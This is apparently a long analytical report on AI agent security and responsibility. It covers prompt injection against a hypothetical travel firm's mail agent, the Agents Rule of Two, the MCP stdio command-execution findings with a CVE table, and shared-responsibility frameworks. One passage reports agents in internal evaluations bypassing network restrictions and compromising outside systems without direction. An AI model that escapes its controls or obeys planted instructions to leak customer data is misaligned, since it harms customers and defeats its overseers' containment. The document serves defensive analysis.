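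The projects have to do some of the remaining work themselves. RyotaK also examined the setting that lets anyone trigger the agent, which Anthropic's documentation marked as risky. Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues had the setting switched on, and many projects copied the example. Anthropic could help all of them at once by changing defaults. For instance, it turned off a public summary of each run that could leak secrets. But it could not withdraw permissions that each project had granted in its own files, so RyotaK advises every project to check whether it uses the setting.

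The problem also affected projects outside Anthropic. On 17 February an attacker exploited a similar misconfiguration in the workflows of Cline, another coding agent. The Comment and Control disclosures covered GitHub agents from more than one vendor.

### The Rule of Two

For projects that run such agents, Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two". It comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which the company published on 31 October 2025. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session:

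- it can process untrustworthy input;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside.

Meta took the form of the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, which tells its programmers not to combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege in one piece of code. The content comes more from the "lethal trifecta" described by the software developer Simon Willison. Meta's version of the third property is broader, covering changes to records as well as sending data. It therefore applies to the $0 trip in the Copilot Studio test, where the company could lose money without any data leaving the system.

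Microsoft advises never combining all three properties in one workflow. If a task needs all three, Meta allows it as long as a person approves the agent's actions or another reliable check takes that person's place.

The travel firm's agent has all three. The firm could remove the untrustworthy input by accepting mail only from known senders, but that would block most new customers. It could take away the customer files, but then the agent could not look up a booking. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's outgoing actions. Meta proposes similar restrictions for a hypothetical travel assistant that searches the web and holds a traveller's private information. A person confirms each reservation or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself.

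Deployers can easily apply the rule because they do not have to judge how well the model resists manipulation. But an agent with only two of the properties can still give a customer false information, and Meta warns that a person may approve a request without reading it.

### A 95% filter and a removed permission

The travel firm could instead buy a filter that detects planted instructions. If outsiders send the firm 1,000 messages containing such instructions, the filter stops 95% of them, and the agent obeys the rest, then 50 attempts succeed.

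The filter has cut the number of successful attacks from 1,000 to 50, but it has hardly reduced the harm, because the first success can take all 400 passport records and the other 49 would take the same records again. If each message independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that the filter stops all 1,000 is 0.95^1,000, which is effectively zero. A leak becomes more likely than not by the fourteenth message. Even a filter that stopped 99.9% of attacks would leave a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. A real attacker could do better by learning from each failure.

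If the firm removes the agent's permission to send mail outside the firm, none of the 1,000 attempts gets passport details out by mail, even if the model obeys every one.

If the agent can no longer send mail by itself, a clerk has to check and send each draft. If the agent drafts 200 messages a day and each takes the clerk 30 seconds, the firm spends 100 minutes a day on work it bought the agent to do. A narrower restriction would take less of the clerk's time. The agent could still send mail by itself to listed hotels and airlines and to the address on a booking, and leave everything else to the clerk. If that covered 180 of the 200 messages, the clerk would need ten minutes a day.

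The narrower rule would also have to limit each message to documents from the recipient's own booking, and the mail tool, or the software in front of it, would have to enforce that limit. Otherwise, an outsider could book a cheap trip to become an approved recipient, then use planted text to request other customers' documents.

The filter is still worth having if it is cheap. It would reduce the number of suspicious drafts that reach the clerk, who is more likely to notice one bad message among 20 than among hundreds. It would also help against planted instructions that don't involve outgoing mail, such as a request to alter a booking. For the passport leak, though, the firm should change the permission first.

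### How much to ask of the model

The comparison is relevant to a wider dispute about who should fix prompt injection. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program that runs on it. The model can propose any action, but separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each one against a written policy and blocks those that break it. This protection should hold even if an attacker controls the model's entire output.

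The paper supports this with eleven real attacks on agents. In all eleven, information flowed where a sound policy would have forbidden it, and in at least six the agent had more permission than its task required. The paper selected these cases, so they do not establish how common such failures are, but they do show that designers had options outside the model. Restrictions are also easier to check than retraining. If a deployer removes one more permission and the monitor works properly, every action the monitor blocked before stays blocked, whereas a retrained model may respond differently to an attack that its predecessor resisted.

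The opposing view is that model vendors should make their models more robust, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the dominant view among researchers. The best argument for it is that a handful of vendors supply the models behind most agents, so an improvement by one of them helps thousands of deployers, including those who will never write a policy or hear of the Rule of Two. Controls around the model also have to be built and maintained, and they can prevent an agent from doing useful work. The paper accepts both points and agrees that better models can substantially reduce the number of successful attacks.

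Some harms are also hard to describe in a policy. Suppose planted text led the travel firm's agent to cancel a customer's hotel room. The hotel is an approved recipient, and cancelling rooms is part of the agent's job, so a monitor that checks recipients and permissions would let the message through. Only a better model or a clerk who understood the request could tell that the customer had never asked for it. The paper concedes that rules such as "do not share sensitive data" depend on context that formal policies cannot yet capture.

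Another objection is that capable agents may break out of the controls around them. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used a shared service for downloading software to get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at Hugging Face. No outsider directed them. The paper attributes the failure to gaps in the controls, because the shared service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is persuasive for this incident, but it also means a repair outside the model is only as good as its least-guarded route, as with the two routes to the key in Claude Code.

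Neither side wants the other's work to stop. But a deployer whose agent leaves a path open to customer data can withdraw a permission today and know what that blocks. A more robust model arrives only when the vendor releases it, and it lowers the odds of a successful attack by an amount the deployer cannot measure. Robustness matters most for actions the agent must remain free to take.

### What 272 experts said about responsibility

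The results of the largest recent survey on the question lean towards the model vendors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, including security vulnerabilities in AI systems, which 103 experts listed among their areas of expertise.

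For each of 24 risks, the experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most of them. People affected by AI without using it, like the travel firm's 60 relatives, mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable.

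One participant objected to what they described as the consensus that model developers are primarily responsible for security vulnerabilities. "The model is not where the vulnerability is," this expert wrote, arguing that it is in the wider system and that whoever deploys the system has the main responsibility. A company that serves its own model would also count as a deployer. Another participant observed that models process an administrator's text and a user's text in the same way, so protection has to come from outside the model. They added that outside safeguards also fail. Both comments fit the Claude Code case, where the effective fix was in the software around the model.

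The disagreement may be less sharp than the study's categories make it look. The categories include developers of general-purpose and specialised AI, deployers and infrastructure providers, but there is no separate category for the maker of an agent's software or the provider of a tool. An expert who held Anthropic responsible for the flaw in its GitHub Action would probably have marked "general-purpose developer", whichever of Anthropic's products they had in mind.

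Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that a single rating combined whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how far it contributes to the harm. A median of 5 could therefore mean that experts think model vendors *should* fix security flaws but are less sure they *can*. The panel was also partly self-selected, and only nine participants reported working for a frontier AI company, so few had inside knowledge of the firms that would have to fix the flaws.

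The study is more useful for explaining why a party that can fix a flaw may still do nothing. A developer pays the full cost of its precautions, while the public gets much of the benefit. When the developer also escapes the losses, economists call this a moral hazard. When many actors share responsibility, each can leave the task to the others, which Saeri and colleagues call an "accountability sink". This would happen in the travel firm's case if the model vendor waited for better permissions, the mail service waited for a better model, and the firm kept letting its agent send mail to anyone.

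## When the weakness lies in a shared protocol

The protocol steward could have done little about the travel firm's leak, but it has far more influence over a weakness that many products inherit from its code. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, an April 2026 report by the security company OX Security, describes what the company considers such a weakness in MCP's official code libraries. Anthropic, which created MCP, replied that the behaviour was expected and that developers who use the libraries must check the input they pass to them.

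### How a configuration value becomes a command

An MCP server is a program that offers a tool to an agent. It can run on a remote computer or on the same machine as the agent. When it runs on the same machine, the agent software starts and controls it as a subprocess, and the two exchange messages through standard input and output streams. This method is called stdio, after those streams. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) gives the current rules.

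The agent software finds out which program to start from a configuration entry containing a command and its arguments, the extra words that tell the command what to do. The security firm Cantina traced the next step in the source code of the official Python library, which accepts the two values and starts the program. The library does not check that the command leads to an MCP server. If the command starts some other program, the exchange of messages fails and the library reports an error, but that program has already run, as the security blog flyingpenguin points out in *Ox Security Report*.

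The danger arises when an application lets someone else influence the entry. The command runs with the application's permissions, so whoever chooses it can reach whatever the application can, such as stored keys, databases and chat histories. There is no added risk when developers write the entry on their own laptops, since they could have typed the same command themselves.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that OX first noticed the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that lets developers set up their own local server. OX found the same problem in other products. LangFlow, a program for building agents, let visitors add a server through a web page without logging in. Bisheng required an account but let anyone create one. DocsGPT and Letta showed only remote servers on their web pages, yet their software accepted a local command if someone altered the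 request. Flowise and Upsonic permitted only a few approved commands, but some of those could start other programs. In the coding tool Windsurf, planted text could lead the agent to rewrite its configuration without the user clicking anything.

All of these attacks except the one on Windsurf can work without fooling a model. If the travel firm had built its agent on a platform with an open configuration page, an outsider might have copied the 400 passport records straight from the server, even if the model had resisted every planted instruction.

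### Counts and estimates

The largest figure in OX Security's report is 150 million downloads. flyingpenguin breaks this down into 73 million for the official Python library, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, the last two being packages that depend on the official library. The number of machines at risk must be far smaller, because automated systems often download a package again each time they rebuild a program, and one installation of LiteLLM can also add to the official library's total. A downloaded library also doesn't expose anyone until an application lets outsiders set the command. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main libraries at close to half a billion a month, which is too many for each to be a new installation.

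The figure of about 7,000 public servers comes from OX's count of 7,374 on Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. LangFlow alone had 915 publicly accessible copies. OX also ran commands on six live services with paying customers, the report's strongest evidence that the weakness affects real businesses.

OX estimates that up to 200,000 instances are vulnerable, which is 27 times the number of servers it counted. A deployer deciding how urgently to act should rely on the count and treat the estimate as an upper limit.

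OX also submitted a proof-of-concept malicious server to 11 registries, the catalogues people use to install MCP servers, and 9 accepted it. This result mainly concerns how registries check their entries. Someone who installs a malicious server has chosen to run a stranger's program, and the command that starts it may look ordinary.

### Affected products and their identifiers

OX Security's main report lists ten products, and its *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* adds four named products and three unnamed ones. The table shows the status at the start of August 2026. Some projects may have released fixes that OX had not recorded.

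| Product | Identifier | Repair status |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | No repair listed; all versions affected |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Patched according to the main report, but the advisory gives no repaired version |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hosted service repaired; the advisory still lists version 0.15.0 as affected |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | No repair listed; version 4.3.1 affected |
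| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Repaired in version 3.1.0 |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | No repair listed; versions 3.3.7 to 3.4.4 affected |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | No repair known; the official hosted service is unaffected |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | No repair listed; versions up to 4.10.0 affected |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | No repair listed; version 0.3.1 affected |
| LangFlow | None | No repair listed; all versions affected |
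| Letta | None | Hosted service repaired; copies that people run themselves still affected |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Repaired in version 1.83.7 |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Warning added in version 0.72.0, with no repair |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | No repair listed; all versions affected |

The Flowise entry follows Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*. OX's advisory lists the affected versions as those *above* 3.1.0, probably because the inequality sign was reversed.

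OX's main report lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated the mistake. The correct number for Jaaz is CVE-2026-30616, which appears in OX's own advisory and in *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The evidence for Bisheng's number is weaker. OX's advisory lists it, and so does the Vulners database entry *CVE-2026-33224* (2026), but Vulners takes its description from press coverage.

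This mistake could mislead someone who runs Jaaz. If they searched for the wrong number, they would find Bisheng, which OX marks as patched, but Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33070 · Jaaz · Jaaz* (2026) lists no fixed version of Jaaz.

### The case for leaving the libraries as they are

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. In the reply that flyingpenguin quotes, Anthropic said that launching commands is an explicit part of how stdio servers work and that the design "does represent a secure default." The MCP project explains the reasoning more fully in its own documents.

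Stdio is meant to start programs, so a library that could not run the command in its configuration could not start a local server. MCPProxy (2026), the blog of a tool for MCP users, describes Anthropic as technically correct and argues that the only complete fix would be to replace stdio, which would break hundreds of servers.

The word "secure" also makes more sense when stdio is compared with the alternative, a local server that listens on a network port, where other programs on the machine, and sometimes web pages, might reach it. Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends stdio for local servers because it lets only the agent software that started a server reach it, and describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable".

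Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* adds that the libraries do not defend the agent software and a local server from each other. Once someone starts a malicious local server, it can already run code. Patch Day Alert reports a similar argument from ARMO, another security company, that adding a local server is no more dangerous than installing any other software package.

Perhaps the best argument for Anthropic's position is that the library receives the same command whether the machine's owner or a stranger typed it. Only the application knows who filled in the form, whether that person had logged in and what they had permission to do. Of the four tests for finding who can fix a flaw, the steward does worst on the one about information.

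Other maintainers gave OX similar answers. LangChain, which makes a popular set of components for building agents, said that application developers must validate untrusted input. FastMCP replied that stdio starts a subprocess "by design, per the MCP specification." Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, pointed out that users must approve changes to its configuration file. Google's Gemini-CLI team acknowledged the issue but did not plan to fix it soon. OX names 13 projects that rejected its findings, including software from Amazon and NVIDIA.

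These refusals partly repeat the same opinion, so they are weaker support for Anthropic than their number might suggest. FastMCP cited the specification as its reason, so its reply depends on the decision that OX was disputing. When a steward declares a behaviour intended, every project that implements the standard can give that answer to anyone who reports it.

Some of the 13 argued instead that the command runs inside a sandbox and cannot reach other users' data. OX agrees that this protects the data but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the origin of other traffic. In that case the harm would fall on the deployer, who would pay for the computing time.

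### The case for a change upstream

OX Security argues that a mistake made in so many places has a common cause. Its advisory names 14 products and also lists five similar flaws that other researchers reported separately in 2025 and 2026, including one in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers. Each maintainer who fixes such a flaw protects only their own users, and the next developer to build on the libraries can make the same mistake.

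OX asked for four changes. Agent software would start a server only from a manifest, a file that declares in advance what will run. The libraries would block risky commands by default. Developers would have to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before using a command whose arguments can change. Registries would require each server to have a security manifest signed by a verified developer. In OX's view, a manifest rule or a list of allowed commands in the official libraries would instantly protect every project that depends on them.

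Flowise is OX's best example. Its developers allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, as Anthropic says application developers should. OX got past the filter in one step. Flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival way of running agents safely, says this bypass defeats the argument that checking input is the developers' job.

The example also weakens one of OX's own proposals, because Flowise's filter was itself a list of allowed commands. If the official libraries had contained a similar list, it could have failed in the same way, and in every project at once. A useful list would have to control the arguments as well as the commands, and many legitimate servers need arguments that no steward could foresee. But the Flowise case also shows that this sort of check is hard to write, which is a reason to have specialists write it once rather than leave hundreds of small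 projects to try.

### Who governs MCP

OX's report describes MCP as maintained by Anthropic, but Anthropic had donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation a month before OX contacted the company. Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the donation on 9 December 2025. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit organisation that also hosts the Kubernetes project. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI made the founding contributions (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

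The transfer changed who owns the project more than who makes its technical decisions. As mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* explains, MCP now belongs to a legal entity of the Linux Foundation, and the new foundation's governing board handles strategic investment. The existing hierarchy of maintainers still decides on specification changes through the same public proposal process. Anthropic said the governance model would stay the same. David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP at Anthropic, signed the December announcement as lead core maintainer.

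Anthropic could therefore refuse OX's request on its own behalf, but the formal decision on whether to change the behaviour now belongs to the MCP maintainers. Anthropic's staff have considerable influence over that decision, though the maintainers include people from outside the company.

The maintainers published a new version of the specification on 28 July 2026, more than three months after OX's report. The agent software still launches a local server as a subprocess, as in Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025), and no rule requires it to check the command first. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the differences between the two versions and contains nothing about how local servers start. Cantina's account of the Python library, current in August, still describes the library as taking a command and running it.

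After OX's first report, Anthropic updated a security document to advise caution with stdio, according to flyingpenguin. The Model Context Protocol's guidance now requires agent software that installs local servers with one click to show the user the exact, full command and wait for approval. It also recommends running the server in a sandbox.

An approval step helps a user when someone is trying to trick them into installing a malicious server. It would not help LangFlow, where the user is the attacker and would approve their own command. The sandbox would help in both cases, but the guidance only recommends it. The Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group lists the isolation of stdio servers among its topics, which it examines and passes to the groups that can act on them.

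### Repairing 200 projects or one set of libraries

According to OX, more than 200 open-source projects are affected. If 200 projects each had an 80% chance of patching, on average 160 would patch and 40 would stay exposed. If the projects decided independently, the chance that all 200 patch would be effectively zero.

An 80% repair rate is optimistic. Of the 14 products in the table, only LiteLLM, Flowise, Bisheng and DocsGPT have a recorded repair to the product, and the records for the last two are incomplete. If only 4 in 14 of the 200 projects were repaired, about 143 would stay exposed. OX's list isn't a random sample or fully up to date, so the true rate could be considerably better, but nothing in the list suggests that downstream repair is close to finished.

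Only one group of maintainers has to make an upstream change, but each project is protected only once it adopts the new version of the library. If 80% of the 200 adopt it, 40 stay exposed, as before. The upstream change is still better, because updating a library is routine work that requires no knowledge of the flaw, so more projects are likely to do it, and because projects that start later are protected from their first day. Using both kinds of repair protects more projects than using one. If either is enough to protect a project, and 80% of projects make each one independently, only 8 of the 200 are left with neither.

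Against this stands the cost to people whose servers work perfectly well today. The four changes that OX proposed differ greatly in what they would break and in what they would leave open:

| Change | Working uses it would disturb | Exposure it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Start servers only from a manifest | Every local server that lacks one | Applications that let outsiders supply the manifest |
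| Block risky commands by default | Servers that start through a blocked command, including developers' own programs | Permitted commands that can start other programs |
| Require a dangerous mode for changeable arguments | Applications that build commands as they run, until a developer adds the setting | Applications whose developers switch it on without adding checks |
| Verify publishers in registries | Servers from publishers without verification | Commands that arrive through web forms or planted text |

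MCP's maintainers counted 10,000 active servers in December 2025. If a list of blocked commands stopped 5% of them, 500 servers would fail until somebody changed a setting. That is more than 40, but the two harms are very different. When a server fails to start, it produces an error message and whoever sees it can usually fix the problem, while an exposed server gives no sign of trouble and the people whose data is on it can do nothing about it.

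The maintainers have shown they will break working software for a good enough reason. The July version removed sessions and the opening exchange between agent software and server, and the maintainers admitted in the Model Context Protocol announcement that some developers would face migration work. The project also introduced a minimum of twelve months' notice before it removes a feature. A similar period for stdio would give developers time to adapt, but it would leave the current behaviour in place for another year.

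The dangerous mode looks like the best of the four changes. It requires the least from existing users, and the library doesn't have to judge whether a command is safe, because the developer declares that the command may vary. LangFlow's developers might well switch the mode on, since their product lets users add any server they like, but they would then have made that choice knowingly. A small agent library called llmist already does something comparable. Its *MCP Security* document says that llmist checks each command against a default list before starting a server, and that developers can explicitly override the list. Because llmist had far fewer users than the official libraries, its check could break far fewer existing setups.

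Deployers need to protect their systems before this argument is settled. OX Security advises them to keep configuration pages off the public internet, let users choose only from commands the deployer has set in advance, and run the software in a sandbox. These are the only protections now available for products that haven't been fixed.

### When documented behaviour is still a flaw

When maintainers call a behavior "by design", they mean that the software works as they intended. That doesn't settle whether the design is good, or who suffers if it isn't. Software has to do some dangerous things, and a maintainer who accepted every report about them would end up removing useful features. Rejecting a report for this reason is convincing when the person who chooses the risky action is also the person it could harm, as with a developer who starts a server on their own laptop, but much less so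 when a stranger chooses the command and a company's customers lose their data.

The MCP project's policy fits the first situation better than the second. It describes a trust boundary between the agent software and the server, and the library doesn't protect either from the other. In most of OX's cases, the attacker starts outside both and gets an application to launch something on their behalf.

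The same mistake repeated across products is also evidence about the design they share. If one product passes a stranger's text to a library that runs commands, its developers made a mistake, but when 14 products do it, including two whose developers had seen the danger and tried to filter it, the library has probably made the mistake too easy. The evidence is limited because few projects have been checked. flyingpenguin puts the number of code repositories that depend on the Python library at more than 32,000, and OX's 200 projects would be well under 1% of them. Among the rest, the rate of error could be much higher, or most developers may have understood the risk.

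Documentation should count in a steward's favour only if developers are likely to read it before they make the choice. A caution that appeared after OX's first report could not have helped developers who had already built their products. A setting that developers must switch on is harder to miss than a paragraph in a security document, and it reaches those who never look for security advice.

On this reasoning, OX goes too far in calling the launching of commands a critical vulnerability at the core of MCP. LangFlow's open configuration page is LangFlow's flaw, and would be under any version of the protocol. But MCP's maintainers are responsible for the default. The official libraries treat a fixed command and one assembled from a stranger's input the same way, and the maintainers could require developers to mark the difference with modest extra work for existing users. They should repair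 that omission as their own flaw, even though the behaviour is documented and every affected application also needs fixing.

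## What shared-responsibility models assign and what they leave open

Anthropic's reply to OX Security relied on a division of labour in which MCP's libraries start programs and the developers who use them check the input. Cloud companies publish such divisions as tables called shared-responsibility models, and several organisations have now written versions for AI. When the travel firm asks its suppliers about the leaked passport records, one of them may well answer with such a table. The firm then needs to know whether the table determines who must make the repair.

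### The cloud model

The original model gives each duty to the party that controls the thing in question. According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), the vendor secures the cloud's own resources and the buyer secures whatever it puts inside them. The position of the line depends on what the customer buys:

| What the customer buys | Provider secures | Customer secures |
|---|---|---|
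| Rented infrastructure (IaaS) | Buildings, machines and network | Operating system, programs, accounts and data |
| A managed platform (PaaS) | All of that, plus the operating system and the platform's software | Its own programs, accounts and data |
| Finished software (SaaS) | Almost the whole system | Accounts, permissions and the data it enters |

Suppose a retailer keeps its order records in rented storage and an employee makes the folder public by mistake. The provider cannot tell that this is a mistake, because other customers make folders public on purpose, for example to show images on a website. The retailer made the error, knows what is in the folder, and can close it in a minute, so a responsibility table that assigns folder settings to the customer directs complaints to the right party.

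Customers still took time to accept the split. According to SiliconANGLE, many early ones believed that the vendor would safeguard any data they put in the cloud. PointGuard AI's *Debating AI Security Shared Responsibility While the House is On Fire*, a blog post from a company that sells AI security software, counts 28 areas of control in Microsoft's cloud model, only six of them shared. Providers, customers and regulators needed years to agree even on that model. Return on Security's shared-responsibility model for AI has close to 100 areas, 30 of them shared. The comparison is rough because the two models divide the work differently, but in each shared area, both sides can wait for the other to act.

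Agents differ from cloud storage in two relevant ways. The retailer could have found its mistake by checking one setting, whereas the travel firm's leak came from combining a model, a mail tool and a set of permissions that were each acceptable elsewhere. Storage software also enforces its settings every time, but a model resists planted text only some of the time. A customer can therefore follow the supplier's setup recommendations and still lose data because the supplier's part failed.

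### Five frameworks for AI

Microsoft applies the cloud model's rule that security duties generally belong to whoever performs the task, and divides those tasks into three layers. The *platform* runs the model and needs a safety system that filters harmful input and output. The *application* connects the model to data and plugins, and needs its own safety system to inspect what enters the prompt and what passes to and from the plugins. *Usage* covers accounts, access controls, data governance and staff training. A company that buys a finished product such as Copilot leaves most of this to the provider, while one that builds on a managed model service takes responsibility for the application layer.

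Microsoft advises customers to start with finished products because these require the least expertise. Microsoft sells such products, but the advice is reasonable for a small company. EchoLeak fits the shared-responsibility model well because Microsoft ran both the platform and the application and fixed the flaw itself.

AWS's *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* sorts systems by autonomy instead of dividing duties between parties. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes four scopes:

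1. The agent can read and recommend but cannot change anything.
2. It can prepare a change, but a person must approve it.
3. A person starts the task, and the agent then acts within set limits without further approval.
4. The agent starts tasks itself and runs continuously with little oversight.

For each scope, AWS discusses six areas of security: identity, memory, logging, containment, operating limits and coordination with other systems. The controls become stricter as the agent's autonomy increases. This helps a company that is buying an agent, because it has to know how much protection the agent needs before it can negotiate who will provide that protection. But AWS addresses its advice to "organizations" in general, which in practice means the deployer.

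The most detailed attempt to name a party for every duty comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May, has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. It also defines eight roles:

- model providers, which train models;
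- model-serving companies, which run them;
- AI platform providers, which supply computing and related services;
- makers of agent platforms and frameworks;
- application developers;
- data providers;
- governance staff, who set an organisation's rules and check compliance;
- users.

CoSAI's central principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. CoSAI borrows a distinction from project management, where the *accountable* party answers for a result and the *responsible* party does the work. In its announcement, CoSAI (2026) says it wants to prevent disputes in which the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. The contributors listed in the announcement include Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, all of which sell technology that the framework covers.

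Anthropic's shorter account, *Trustworthy agents in practice*, divides an agent into the model, the harness (the instructions and guardrails around the model), the tools and the environment (the product and systems in which the agent runs). A well-trained model can still fail because of a loose harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment. Anthropic trains its models to recognise injections, monitors traffic and pays outside testers to attack its systems, but it warns that these safeguards together "are not a guarantee". It asks customers to choose an agent's tools, data and permissions carefully.

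These four parts are a good checklist for an investigator, but they don't establish who is responsible for what, since Anthropic names no owner for the harness or the tools. Anthropic also praises open protocols for letting people design security in once instead of patching each deployment. OX Security made much the same argument for changing MCP's libraries, but Anthropic declined to change them.

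The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief names specific parties. Model developers have continuing work to do against prompt injection, and deployers can confine the agent, limit its access, check inputs and outputs, and keep logs. The brief also lists tool and harness providers, users, and third parties such as merchants whose sites an agent visits. Its guiding principle, that advice to each party should match the layers that party directly controls, is sensible. But most of the brief describes what a party *can* do, so a deployer has little to cite against a supplier that has not done it.

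### The travel firm's leak under each framework

The travel firm's agent combines parts from several suppliers, so none of the three cloud categories fits the whole agent. CoSAI expects this and advises companies to classify each component separately.

The table shows which party would be responsible for each weakness involved in the leak. The last column assumes that the mail service has no setting for restricting recipients.

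| Framework | The model followed a stranger's text | The software sent passport data without a check | The agent could mail anyone | The mail service could not restrict recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Whoever runs the platform, here the model vendor | Whoever runs the application: the agent maker or the firm | The firm | No duty for the mail service |
| AWS | No party named | The firm, by implication | The firm, by implication | No duty for the mail service |
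| CoSAI | Model vendor | Application developer: the agent maker or the firm | The firm for access, the application developer for the connection | No role for the mail service |
| Anthropic | Model vendor, without a guarantee | No party named | The firm | No party named |
| Frontier Model Forum | Model vendor | The firm | The firm | Tool providers named, but with no duty |

All five make the firm at least partly responsible for the agent's permissions. That is the right place to start, because the firm could withdraw the agent's permission to send mail the same day. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly tells a company's security team to verify whom an agent is acting for, since a valid credential does not establish which actions someone authorised.

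AWS goes further in its guidance on identity. It advises that an agent should not let a person or system do more than whoever started the task is entitled to do. In the travel case, the outsider's email started the task, and the outsider was not entitled to anyone's passport details, so a firm that applied this rule would have prevented the leak. But the firm would first have had to find a supplier whose software could enforce the rule, and AWS does not say which supplier that should be.

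The last column is the weakest. If the mail service had enough clients like the travel firm, it would be the least-cost avoider, yet none of the five frameworks would require it to build a recipient list. Dividing duties by layer works fairly well for identifying who owns a defective part, but the cheapest repair can be to a part that has no defect.

### CoSAI's one-party rule

CoSAI tests its own framework on a case much like the travel firm's. A prompt injection gets past the safeguards of a customer-service chatbot and exposes personal data from a connected database. CoSAI names four accountable parties:

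| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documentation of known weaknesses |
| Cloud or AI platform provider | Protections such as isolation between customers, which limit the damage |
| Application developer | Guardrails, input checks and controls on access to data |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and planning for incidents |

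Having four accountable parties can be consistent with a rule of one per component. Several things failed in this case, and naming one party for all of them would be misleading. CoSAI aims to ask which controls failed and who must repair each, instead of whose fault the incident was. That would be real progress for the travel firm.

But the firm can't tell from the list which of the four repairs would be enough, so an investigator still has to replay the incident, making one change at a time.

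The duty that CoSAI gives the model provider is also less demanding than it first appears. No vendor can yet remove a model's susceptibility to planted text, so a vendor can meet the duty mainly by reducing the weakness and documenting what remains. A vendor that publishes an honest warning may have met its duty in full while the firm's agent stays just as exposed. The warning still has some value, because a deployer who reads it has a reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

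Two of the four duties overlap. The application developer is responsible for controls on access to data, and the deploying organisation is responsible for defining which data the chatbot may reach. These duties could be kept separate if the organisation set the limits and the developer enforced them. But if the travel firm never told the agent maker that the agent should not open passport files in response to strangers' emails, and the agent maker never asked, each could say the other was responsible.

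It is also unclear who the application developer is. CoSAI defines the role as integrating a model into a product or service, possibly with light customisation such as writing prompts. The agent maker does that when it writes the software, and so does the travel firm when it writes the agent's standing instructions and connects the mail tool. In either case, the firm is responsible for classifying its data, deciding what the agent may access and planning for incidents. It is responsible for the guardrails, the input checks and the controls on access to data only if it is the developer.

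For instance, either the agent maker or the firm would be at fault for the missing check on outgoing passport data, depending on the reading. The firm should settle this in writing before it starts using the agent.

CoSAI's tables make it harder to assign responsibility in the travel firm's case because they put end users and organizations in one column, "End User/Organization", which is accountable for identity and access management. The firm controls the agent's access, but the 340 customers who email it control only their own requests. A company whose employees are the only users of its agent would not notice the problem.

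Prompt injection also exposes a gap in CoSAI's table of prompt types, which assigns responsibility for each kind of text that reaches a model. On a managed platform, the customer is accountable for user input and shares accountability with the provider for retrieved documents. The outsider's email to the travel firm could count as either, because it arrived as a customer's request would but the agent fetched it from an inbox. Attackers rely on this confusion, so the text the table classifies least clearly is also the most likely to cause an incident.

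Other tables depart from the rule more openly. CoSAI's list of required evidence has two accountable parties for three of the five layers, which is defensible because a layer contains many components and each can still have one owner. The summary matrix is harder to defend because it labels the application layer on rented infrastructure both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". A more detailed table limits the provider's role to managing the underlying infrastructure and its controls, but someone who reads only the summary could cite it for either side.

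### Shared accountability for the most autonomous agents

CoSAI also ranks agents by autonomy, from L0, where the agent only provides information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several domains and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, the user or organisation is responsible for the agent's actions because a person starts each one. The application developer is responsible for the agent's behaviour at L2, where a person approves its plan, and at L3, where a person watches while it works within guardrails.

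At L4, people handle only exceptions. At L4 and above, the agent platform's maker shares accountability with the application developer, so the rule that a single party is accountable does not apply to the agents that act with the least supervision.

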